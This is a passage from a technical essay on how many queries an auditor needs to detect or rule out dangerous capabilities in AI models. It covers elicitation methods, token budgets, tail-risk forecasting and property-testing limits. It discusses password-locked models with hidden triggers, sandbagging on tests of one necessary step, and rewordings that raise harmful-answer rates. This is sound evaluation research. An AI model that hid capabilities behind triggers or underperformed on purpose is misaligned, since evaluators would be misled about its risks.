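The count falls if several methods work. If five of the 50 elicit the capability at p = 0.3, a run with a randomly chosen method succeeds 3% of the time, and 99 runs are enough. The count rises if methods can be combined, because the number of combinations grows quickly. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists five kinds of method, including prompts that encourage strategic thinking, tools such as a command line, and several copies of the model that criticise each other. Using or omitting each kind gives 32 combinations,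 which take 288 runs at p = 0.3. Ten such options give 1,024 combinations and take 9,216 runs.

The evidence suggests that the best elicitation method for one model often isn't the best for the next, so an auditor can't rely on reusing it to avoid most of these queries. AISI says current methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares scaffolds for coding agents and finds that their ranking reversed when the underlying model changed. Comparing just two scaffolds with the same model on the study's single task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each scaffold.

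If the best method also varies by domain, the number of pairs to test is the number of domains times the number of methods. Twenty domains and 50 methods make 1,000 pairs, which takes 9,000 runs at nine runs per pair. Skipping methods is risky because elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, according to research AISI cites.

### Many tasks or many attempts

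Within one domain and one method, the auditor must still choose between trying more tasks and repeating the same ones. Suppose a model can solve 5% of tasks, each with probability 0.5 per attempt, and never solves the rest. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one success in 100 runs.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 92% |
| 50 | 2 | 85% |
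| 20 | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 10 | 40% |

The model can't solve 95% of the tasks, and repeating one of those wastes the run. An auditor who chooses ten tasks has a 60% chance of choosing none that the model can solve. When tasks are drawn at random and cost nothing to create, attempting each task once is never worse than making the same number of attempts on fewer tasks. The two designs are equally good only if every task has the same success rate.

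Experiments on coding tasks suggest that success is concentrated in this way. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed every attempt at 83 tasks, succeeded every time at 10, and had mixed results on 35. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models five times each. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

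Zhou and colleagues also calculate how repetition affects the precision of an average score. With N tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the score is

(σ² + w/R)/N,

where σ² is the variance of the success rate between tasks and w is the average variance between runs of the same task. Repetition reduces only the second term. In their data, even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by just 14% for the median model. These models ran at a low temperature, a setting that reduces the randomness of their output, so repetition might help more at higher temperatures.

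The answer reverses when building a task takes far more effort than running it once, as it can for a realistic cyber range. Suppose that in the example above, building a task takes as much effort as 20 runs, and the auditor can do the equivalent of 1,200 runs in total. The auditor then detects the capability 76% of the time with one attempt at each of 57 tasks, and 91% of the time with four attempts at each of 50 tasks.

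For estimating a score, Zhou and colleagues find that the best number of runs per task is √(wc/σ²), where c is the cost of a new task divided by the cost of a run. On their benchmark, repeating tasks becomes worthwhile once a new task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per task are best when it costs about 88 times as much. In the detection example, a second attempt is worthwhile once a new task costs about as much as a run, because the model has an even chance of failing a solvable task on the first attempt.

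Depth is also better when the question concerns one particular task, such as whether a model can reproduce a specific attack. Some repetition helps an auditor establish the precision of a score on a fixed set of tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, where the target is the average over all 4,400 runs. One run per task may give the right average, but the auditor can't tell whether the other four would have given the same result, so the confidence interval has to stay wide.

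Cheng and colleagues run each of 880 tasks once and repeat 220 of them, chosen at random, for a total of 1,100 runs. If the repeats mostly agree with the first runs, the auditor can justify a narrower interval for the score. Compared with choosing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, this method gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction in width was 31%. It gives a more precise score on those 880 tasks but doesn't make it easier to find a capability that none of them tests.

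### Runs that stop too early

All these counts assume a fixed run length. An AI agent uses tokens as it reads, reasons and acts, and auditors usually stop it when it reaches a limit. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical evaluations allow. AISI had raised its limit to as much as 50 million tokens per attempt, and the security company Irregular had raised its limit to as much as 1,000 turns.

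On AISI's tasks, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a later AISI paper, reports that the success rates of all ten models tested on AISI's narrower cyber tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens. On the cyber ranges, AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million.

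Let p(B) be the probability that the model succeeds in a run limited to B tokens. If the limit doesn't change how the agent works before reaching it, raising B cannot lower p(B), because every run that would have succeeded within the old limit still succeeds. A model with a low limit is in effect a weaker system, and repeating the capped runs only measures that weaker system more precisely.

Many short runs can sometimes detect a capability with fewer tokens than a few long ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Detecting the capability with 95% probability would take 59 short runs, using at most 118 million tokens, or nine long runs, using up to 450 million. But if a task always requires more than 10 million tokens, no number of 2-million-token runs will show that the model can do it.

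A low token limit may exclude the tasks that matter most for safety. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, finds that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long with 80% reliability. With 50 million, they could complete tasks about 14 hours long at the same reliability. The relationship varies considerably between tasks, and AISI has tested it only in cybersecurity and software engineering.

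More tokens don't help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, a test of medical reasoning, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI cautions that its samples in the March study were too small to estimate success rates precisely. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gives each model only five attempts per task, so short runs may occasionally solve some of the tasks that only long runs solved in its tests.

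The same paper compares one long run with ten runs that share its token budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeds. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a computer's command line, splitting raised the score from 66% to 72%, but only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. Below that, each of the ten runs was too short to make enough progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on a set of 12 advanced mathematics problems three of them did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

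An auditor can check for this problem by plotting success against tokens used. If the curve is still rising when the runs stop, the measured rate is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at 50 million tokens. At that price, the 450 runs needed to try 50 elicitation methods would cost about $4,500, and the 9,000 runs needed to repeat this in 20 domains would cost about $90,000.

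## What can a small audit say about billions of uses?

An audit of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing an event that happens once in 100,000 uses. ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*, so an event this rare would happen there about 25,000 times a day. OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

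Counting failed runs can't close the gap between a small audit and billions of uses. By the rule of three, if all 1,000 runs in an audit fail, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean up to 7.5 million successes in one day of ChatGPT's traffic. To show that a deployment will produce fewer than one success on average, the audit would need three times as many runs as the deployment has uses.

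It is also hard to tell a reliable model from a far more reliable one with a small audit. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares accuracies of 99.9% and 99.999%, or 1,000 and 10 failures per million queries. A test of 1,000 queries could easily show no failures at either accuracy.

### Measuring near misses

A query that fails once might still succeed on one run in a thousand, so an auditor can learn more from a query than whether one run succeeded. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's output shows the behaviour in question. They use these probabilities for a small set of queries to forecast the highest one in a much larger set.

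Models often have a low but nonzero probability of complying with a harmful request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

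The forecast takes five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p, and spreads out probabilities that are all close to zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share S of all possible queries that score at least as high as i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = c − λψ, to these ten points by least squares.
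5. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n should reach, ψ(n) = (c + ln n)/λ, and convert it back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) infer the rule i/(m + 1) from plots by Jones and colleagues, who don't state it.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three families. For the Gumbel family, ln S falls almost linearly once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with how regularly a language model's error falls as its training grows. That analogy isn't a proof, so whether to trust the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

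### A worked example

Suppose an auditor measures 999 queries, and the ten highest scores lie exactly on a line. The table shows four of these scores, followed by three forecasts.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tenth highest) | 0.01% | −2.22 | Measured |
| 1 in 200 (fifth highest) | 0.057% | −2.01 | Measured |
| 1 in 500 (second highest) | 0.34% | −1.74 | Measured |
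| 1 in 1,000 (highest) | 1% | −1.53 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | −0.83 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32% | −0.14 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 56% | 0.55 | Forecast |

The fitted line is ln S = −11.98 − 3.32ψ. For n = 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so the forecast score is ψ = (−11.98 + 11.51)/3.32 = −0.14, which corresponds to a probability p of 32%. Each tenfold increase in n adds 0.69 to the score, which halves −ln p.

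If the auditor had run each of the 999 queries only once, the chance of seeing any success would have been about 2%. Yet if the line holds, 100,000 uses will produce 5.7 successes on average. About four-fifths of these will come from kinds of query rarer than 1 in 1,000, and the audit probably contained few or none of those kinds.

The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the highest elicitation probability had been 5% instead of 1%, with the other nine unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 68% instead of 32%.

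### Results on Claude models

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each. The models under test were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, the versions before training as an assistant. Most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass to compute from a model's token probabilities.

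The researchers used separate evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude at 10,000 deployment queries, and from 1.3 to 1.2 at 90,000.

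For comparison, the researchers also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −ln p is log-normal. The forecast from this fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, and it did worse on all three quantities the researchers predicted.

| Quantity forecast | Average error of the straight-line method (orders of magnitude) | Average error of the log-normal method (orders of magnitude) |
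|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one success when each of n queries runs once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, and the straight-line method 34% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line method leans towards caution, since an auditor who knew the exact level that one query in n reaches, and used it as the forecast, would underestimate the highest of n queries 63% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute this caution partly to the i/(m + 1) rule, which on average makes the highest scores look more common than they are and so raises the forecast.

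The deployment sets in these tests were at most about a thousand times larger than their evaluation sets. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover a millionfold increase, and Jones and colleagues did not test whether the line stays straight that far.

### Later tests on other models

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used real user prompts labeled toxic in the public dataset WildChat, and measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 evaluation prompts, the median forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. For each model, at the deployment size where its forecast was worst, the true value was 5 to 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models got larger.

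These figures show that large underestimates occur, but not that they are typical. The figures come from the worst deployment size for each model, and 44 prompts is less than half the smallest evaluation set that Jones and colleagues used. In a related test on the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000.

Angell and colleagues predicted the worst case more successfully, using a related method on 7,725 reworded harmful requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among the rest. The test was easier because the second set was only 2.3 times larger than the first, and a random split puts different wordings of the same request in both sets.

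Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a different method on newer commercial models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. They kept the prompts that produced the longest answers, generated variations on them and repeated the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach the top thousandth. As few as 200 evaluations were enough, but the prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary. The researchers therefore caution that the probabilities aren't estimates of how common the behaviour is in real use.

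### What the extrapolation needs

The audit's queries must come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and past usage is one source of them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in these replies instead of extrapolating from near misses.

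Researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Matching the prompts is therefore not enough for an accurate forecast if the model's tools behave differently in the test.

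Outside auditors usually can't access a company's logs. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Even with perfectly matched conversations, a failure that happens once in 10 million has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million conversations.

When usage changes, a forecast of the worst query is less reliable than a forecast of an average. If a new group of users contributes two queries in every million, the average hardly changes, but their queries may be the most dangerous. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still differ by any chosen amount in their highest scores. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals can cause such a shift.

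The tail must also continue smoothly beyond the audit's highest scores. Suppose one kind of query makes up 1 in 10,000 of both the test and deployment distributions. An audit of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the audit contains none, the fitted line describes only the other queries.

A capability hidden behind a trigger violates this condition completely. A password-locked model might succeed almost always when the prompt contains the password and almost never otherwise. Queries without the password then reveal nothing about how the model behaves with it, so the forecast could be the same as for a model that lacks the capability. Schwarzer and Niekum note that a better forecasting formula can't solve this problem when scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones. They propose training the model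 to make its tail more predictable, but an auditor who can only send queries can't do that.

Finally, the method requires the elicitation probabilities. An auditor with access to token probabilities can calculate the chance of a fixed sentence with little computation, but one who sees only outputs has to run each query many times. In the worked example, the tenth-highest query succeeds once in 10,000 runs. Running all 999 queries 10,000 times each would take about 10 million runs to forecast the risk in 100,000 uses.

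Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually with 100 outputs per query, and counted an output as harmful if it contained a keyword. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. This error was much smaller than in the main experiments, but the elicitation probabilities were also much higher. At 100 outputs each, an evaluation set of 1,000 queries takes 100,000 runs, ten times as many as the 10,000 queries in the largest deployment set. They suggest saving runs by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the top ten.

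### Whether a model will and whether it can

An elicitation probability measures what a model will do when it receives a particular query, and for some risks that is what the auditor wants to know. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The model can select either answer, so only its tendency to choose one is in doubt. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

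The same measurement can mislead about a dangerous capability, because a model that knows how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses to explain it can have the same low elicitation probabilities as a model that doesn't know. A low forecast is then evidence that the refusals will hold for that kind of request at that scale, but not that the knowledge is missing. An attacker might get past the refusals with further training or a better prompt. Even harmless-looking changes in wording can matter. For one request in Angell and colleagues' experiments, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

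High elicitation probabilities can also mislead if the behaviour tested is easier than the capability of interest. Naming an ingredient or completing a set sentence, for example, is much easier than guiding a novice through a whole synthesis. An auditor could define success as completing the full task, but then most queries may never succeed in a practical number of runs. A query with no successes has an estimated probability of zero and no finite score, so an auditor with fewer than ten successful queries can't fit the line as Jones and colleagues do.

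## Can a finite test show that a capability is absent on every input?

A test that finds no successes can show that successes are rare, but it can't show that the model never succeeds, because success on even one untested input would make that claim false.

A finite test can show that a capability is absent on every input only if there is some restriction on what the model could be. If the model could be any function, then for every audit record there is another function that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries and different answers everywhere else. Wu and colleagues prove that limiting the model's complexity is not enough, even though a simple model seems to have less room for exceptions.

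### The hidden interval

Suppose every input is a string of n bits, so there are 2^n possible inputs. Let f(x) be 1 if the model succeeds at the dangerous task on input x, and 0 if it fails. The auditor wants to know how many inputs give 1, to within an error of M, with probability at least 2/3. The auditor may use any procedure, random or adaptive, that makes at most m queries. Wu and colleagues count a model's errors instead of its successes, but the mathematics is the same. Their theorem says that no procedure works for every f that a small circuit can compute if

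m(2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2).

A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, such as AND and OR, and "small" means that the number of gates is proportional to n.

The proof reads each input as a binary number and chooses f at random. With probability 1/2, f is 0 everywhere. Otherwise f is 1 on an interval of w = 2M + 1 consecutive inputs with a random starting point, and 0 elsewhere. The argument then runs as follows:

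1. Take any procedure that uses no randomness of its own. As long as every answer is 0, it has nothing to react to, so it always makes the same m queries.
2. Each of these queries falls in the interval with a probability of about w/2^n. The chance that any of them does is at most about mw/2^n, which the condition keeps to 1/4 or less.
3. So with probability at least 3/4, a function with an interval gives only zeros, just as the always-0 function does.
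4. After a record of only zeros, the procedure has to report one number. If the number is M or less, it is off by more than M when there is an interval, because the true count is 2M + 1. If the number is more than M, it is wrong when f is 0 everywhere.
5. The procedure therefore fails with probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, which is more than the permitted 1/3.

A randomised procedure amounts to a random choice among fixed procedures, so its average failure rate over these functions is also at least 3/8. It therefore has a failure rate of at least 3/8 on at least one of these functions.

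A small circuit can compute such a function. It stores the two ends of the interval and checks that the input lies between them. Comparing an n-bit number with a fixed one takes one or two gates per bit, so about 120 gates are enough for 40-bit inputs.

With n = 40 and M = 1,000, there are about 1.1 trillion inputs. A quarter of that, divided by 2,001, is about 137 million. An auditor with 137 million queries therefore can't reliably count the successes to within 1,000, even though that is more than a million queries for each gate in the circuit. The limit on complexity doesn't help because each failed query rules out at most 2,001 of the trillion or so places where the interval could start.

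If the auditor drew the inputs at random, the same 137 million failures would still be strong evidence that successes are rare, because the rule of three would exclude any success rate above about 1 in 46 million. But with 1.1 trillion inputs, that rate still allows about 24,000 successes. An auditor who can't accept even one success would need more than 274 billion queries. Each extra bit of input length doubles the bound. A 20-character prompt at 7 bits per character has 140 bits, and even with M = 1,000 the bound is above 10^38 queries.

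The theorem describes the worst case. It shows that every procedure fails on some simple function, but it doesn't show that real models resemble that function. A password-locked model can resemble it closely, however. If the password has to come first in the prompt, the inputs that begin with it are consecutive when read as binary numbers, so they form the kind of interval used in the proof. Wu and colleagues prove their result only for circuits, but they expect similar limits for neural networks, including the transformers used in today's language models.

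### What the linearity test gains from structure

Some restrictions reduce the count enormously. The standard example is linearity. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of inputs x and y, where addition is modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0) and strings are added bit by bit. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) explains that the linear functions are exactly the parity functions. Each parity function has a set of positions and outputs 1 if the input has an odd number of ones in those positions. The always-0 function is the parity function of the empty set.

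The identity gives f's value on any string from its values on strings with a single one. For example, a string with ones in positions 2 and 5 is the sum of two strings that each contain a single one, so f's value on it is the sum of its values on those two. There are n strings with a single one, so n queries are enough to learn f everywhere. Fewer queries can't identify f with certainty, because there are 2^n parity functions and each answer gives only one bit.

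Checking whether an unknown function is linear can take far fewer queries than learning it. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published the test in 1993, in work that *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) calls the unofficial beginning of property testing. It has three steps:

1. Pick two inputs x and y at random, and query f at x, y and x + y.
2. Reject if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y).
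3. Repeat on the order of 1/ε times, and accept if no round rejects.

A linear function always passes. The harder part is to show that a function far from linear often fails, and Fourier analysis gives a short proof. For each parity function g, let c(g) be the share of inputs on which f agrees with g minus the share on which it disagrees. The squares of these numbers add up to 1, and a round passes with probability

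1/2 + (1/2) Σ c(g)³.

The squares of the c(g) add up to 1, so the sum of their cubes can't exceed the largest c(g). If f is ε-far from every parity function, the largest c(g) is at most 1 − 2ε. Each round then passes with probability at most 1 − ε.

For ε = 1%, 299 rounds give a 95% chance of rejection, the same count as for a success rate of 1%. This takes 897 queries, regardless of input length. An auditor could instead assume f is linear, learn it from n queries, and compare the resulting predictions with f's answers on 299 random inputs. This takes n + 299 queries, which is more than 897 when n exceeds 598.

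The saving depends on choosing related queries. Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024), in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, note that a tester who sees f only on random inputs needs on the order of n + 1/ε of them, which grows with the input length n. They also show that no tester works if an opponent can change too many of f's values after each answer. For ε = 1%, the limit is about 0.2% of all values. Linearity also takes unusually few queries to test. The simple test for whether a function is monotone, for example, compares neighbouring inputs and needs more queries as n grows.

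Passing the linearity test shows only that f is probably close to linear. The interval function from the theorem differs from the always-0 function on about 1 in 549 million inputs. Each round queries three inputs, so its chance of exposing the interval is at most about 1 in 183 million. A model with a small hidden exception would almost certainly pass.

Linearity offers a way to remove such exceptions without finding them. Suppose f agrees with a linear function g on all but a share ε of inputs. To find g(x) for any x, one can pick a random string r and compute f(x + r) + f(r). Each query is uniformly random, so both answers match g with probability at least 1 − 2ε, in which case their sum is g(x). *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes this self-correction as the key idea behind the linearity test. Answering every request this way would suppress the hidden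 interval on every input, with an error probability below 1 in 200 million. A language model's answers satisfy no obvious identity of this kind.

An auditor can rule out exceptions entirely only if something guarantees that f is exactly a parity function. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. At least one bit position is included in one function but not the other, so flipping that bit changes only one function's output. If the inputs are grouped into pairs that differ only in that bit, the two functions therefore disagree on exactly one input in each pair.

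A parity function that isn't 0 everywhere is 1 on half of all inputs, so it can't be a small hidden exception. A test of 20 random queries misses it about once in a million times. Wu and colleagues mention parity functions as a class for which random sampling is enough. The table compares what a test can show under different assumptions for 40-bit inputs.

| What the auditor knows about f | Queries needed to conclude that f is 0 everywhere |
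|---|---|
| It is a parity function | 5 random queries for a 97% chance of detecting any other function, or 40 chosen queries for certainty |
| It is 0 everywhere or 1 on a single interval of 2,001 inputs | About 549 million evenly spaced queries for certainty |
| A small circuit computes it | More than 274 billion |

A low query count therefore always depends on an assumption about the class of models considered. The auditor can't confirm that assumption with the same few queries, because the always-0 function, which is linear, and the interval function, which isn't, give the same answers to almost any short list of queries. Evidence for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the developer built the model. Wu and colleagues recommend that anyone certifying a capability state the assumptions the guarantee needs.

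### Does failing the easier steps rule out the whole task?

*Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* explains that property testers work well when a global violation of the property forces many local violations. The equivalent for a dangerous capability would be a skill that a model can't have without showing signs of it on many easier tasks. Complex tasks may relate to their steps in this way. For instance, a model that can't write working code presumably can't write a working computer virus.

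Developers use this reasoning in inability arguments, where they claim that a model couldn't cause some harm even if nobody tried to prevent it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct arguments, based on tests of the harmful act itself, from indirect ones, based on evidence that the model lacks a skill the act requires. Its example of a direct standard is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Meeting that standard takes 4,603 runs per task with no successes. According to the paper, realistic tests of manipulation also need human participants, so testing one necessary skill could take much less work.

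If every successful run of a task includes success at a certain step, the model can't complete the task more often than it completes that step. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposes breaking a capability into component skills, estimating the probability that the model can perform tasks that test each skill, and combining the estimates.

Testing each step of an attack separately can take far fewer runs than testing the whole attack. Suppose an attack has five necessary steps, and the auditor wants to rule out a model that completes the whole attack once in 1,000 attempts. Testing the attack directly takes 2,995 failed runs. If success at each step is independent of success at the others, the five success rates multiply to 0.001, so their geometric mean is 25%. The auditor then needs only three attempts at each step, because such a model has at most a 1.3%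 chance of failing all 15, whatever its individual success rates are.

This saving requires the model to fail at all five steps. If it always succeeds at four of them, the attack succeeds as often as the fifth step, and the auditor again needs 2,995 failures, all at that step. The saving also disappears if the steps succeed together. A model might perform all five steps on one target in 1,000 and none on any other, or only when a trigger is present. Each step and the whole attack then succeed 0.1% of the time. Assuming that the steps are independent rules out a hidden exception in advance, much as assuming that f is a parity function does.

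### How rule-out tests have fared

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model in February 2026, Anthropic used easier tasks to assess whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It built a suite of small research tasks, some of them scaled-down versions of its own projects, and argued that a model unable to do most of them would not meet expectations for the job. If the model scored below 0.6, Anthropic could be confident that it lacked the capability. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 and the previous model, Opus 4.5, had scored 0.604, both above the threshold.

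Once a model scores above the threshold, the test can no longer rule out that it can do the job, though the score doesn't show that it can. Anthropic's decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Five initially answered that the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, or already could. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the final count as 0 of 16. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had predicted that inability arguments would stop being central as models crossed dangerous thresholds.

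Some of Anthropic's results fit the idea that a whole task is at least as hard as each of its parts. One test asked models to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and also get past screening by companies that make DNA. Every model could do one or the other, but none could reliably do both. Failing either part would therefore have been good evidence that a model couldn't do the whole task, but succeeding at each part separately was not evidence that it could.

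A trial on virus-reconstruction protocols gives similar support. Experts with PhDs who used Opus 4.6 wrote protocols with an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. If the failures were independent, only about 1 protocol in 3,700 would contain none. Anthropic's rule-out threshold for this trial is an average of 1.8 failures. At that average, 15% of protocols would contain none under the same assumption, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal. Failures probably cluster in the work of weaker participants, which would make flawless protocols more common than these estimates.

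The argument is weaker when the easier tasks are not steps of the harder one. Anthropic used 45 software-repair tasks as an early checkpoint, with a threshold of 22.5 solved on average. Opus 4.6 solved 21.2, but it passed the thresholds for most of the machine-learning tasks in a set that Anthropic describes as harder. In one of them, it sped up the training of a small language model by a factor of 34, well above the threshold of 4. An auditor who concluded from the missed checkpoint that the model would fail the harder tasks would have been wrong. Because the model missed the checkpoint narrowly, this is better evidence against inferring failure on harder tasks from a score below a threshold than against inferring it from complete failure on the easier ones.

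A step may also fail because of the tools the auditor supplied. On a task of speeding up low-level code, Opus 4.6's best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert needs about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold one.

A model that fails one step of an attack is still dangerous if its user can do that step. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which biologists worked with experts in using language models to plan how to make a crop resistant to a hypothetical engineered pathogen. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two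 groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

The exercise had only five teams and no group working without the model, so it can't support a firm conclusion. But it suggests that an auditor should test the model together with its likely user, because a knowledgeable person can supply steps the model misses. In this exercise, the specialists noticed a conflict between resistance genes that the model hadn't flagged.

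Anthropic still uses a form of the argument for novel chemical and biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5.1 can't replace a world-leading specialist because the model has weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and a tendency to make mistakes that take expertise to catch. For known weapons, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model passes the threshold. It treated the model as passing and applied the corresponding safeguards.

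Deliberate failure is a particular problem for indirect arguments. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* notes that tests of dangerous capabilities assume the model is doing its best. If evaluators conclude that a model can't do a whole task because it fails one necessary step, a sandbagging model has to underperform only on tests of that step. It can do well on everything else, which may make the failure look like an ordinary gap in its skills.

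*Safety Cases* (2024) therefore asks for evidence that the model fails even after fine-tuning on the tasks. It separately assumes that this fine-tuning can bring out hidden skills, that the model won't acquire the skill during deployment, and that the red team (the people who play the attacker) is about as good as real users at finding ways to cause harm. The failed runs support none of these assumptions. If one of them is false, the model could be outside the class for which a few failures were enough.

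## Does choosing each query in light of earlier answers reduce the count?

Auditors usually choose each task or prompt after seeing how the model did on earlier ones. How many queries this saves depends on what they learn from the answers. One clue about where to look next can replace thousands of queries, but if the answers would be the same wherever the dangerous input lies, choosing adaptively doesn't reduce the count.

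### The most that adaptivity can save

An adaptive procedure that asks yes-or-no questions is a decision tree. The first query sits at the root, and each answer leads down one of two branches to the next query. A tree of q queries has one possible first query, at most two possible second queries, at most four possible third queries and so on, which makes at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(q−1) = 2^q − 1

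queries in the whole tree. Someone who asks all of them at once can trace the path that the adaptive procedure would have taken and reach the same verdict. If the procedure makes random choices, one can make those choices first, which leaves a single tree. Canonne and Gur (2018), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, give this as the general limit for Boolean functions, whose answers are 0 or 1. Ten adaptive queries can never achieve more than 1,023 fixed ones.

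If each query has r possible answers, the limit rises to r^q. An agent's transcript can take a vast number of forms, so this limit barely restricts what an auditor might gain by reading transcripts.

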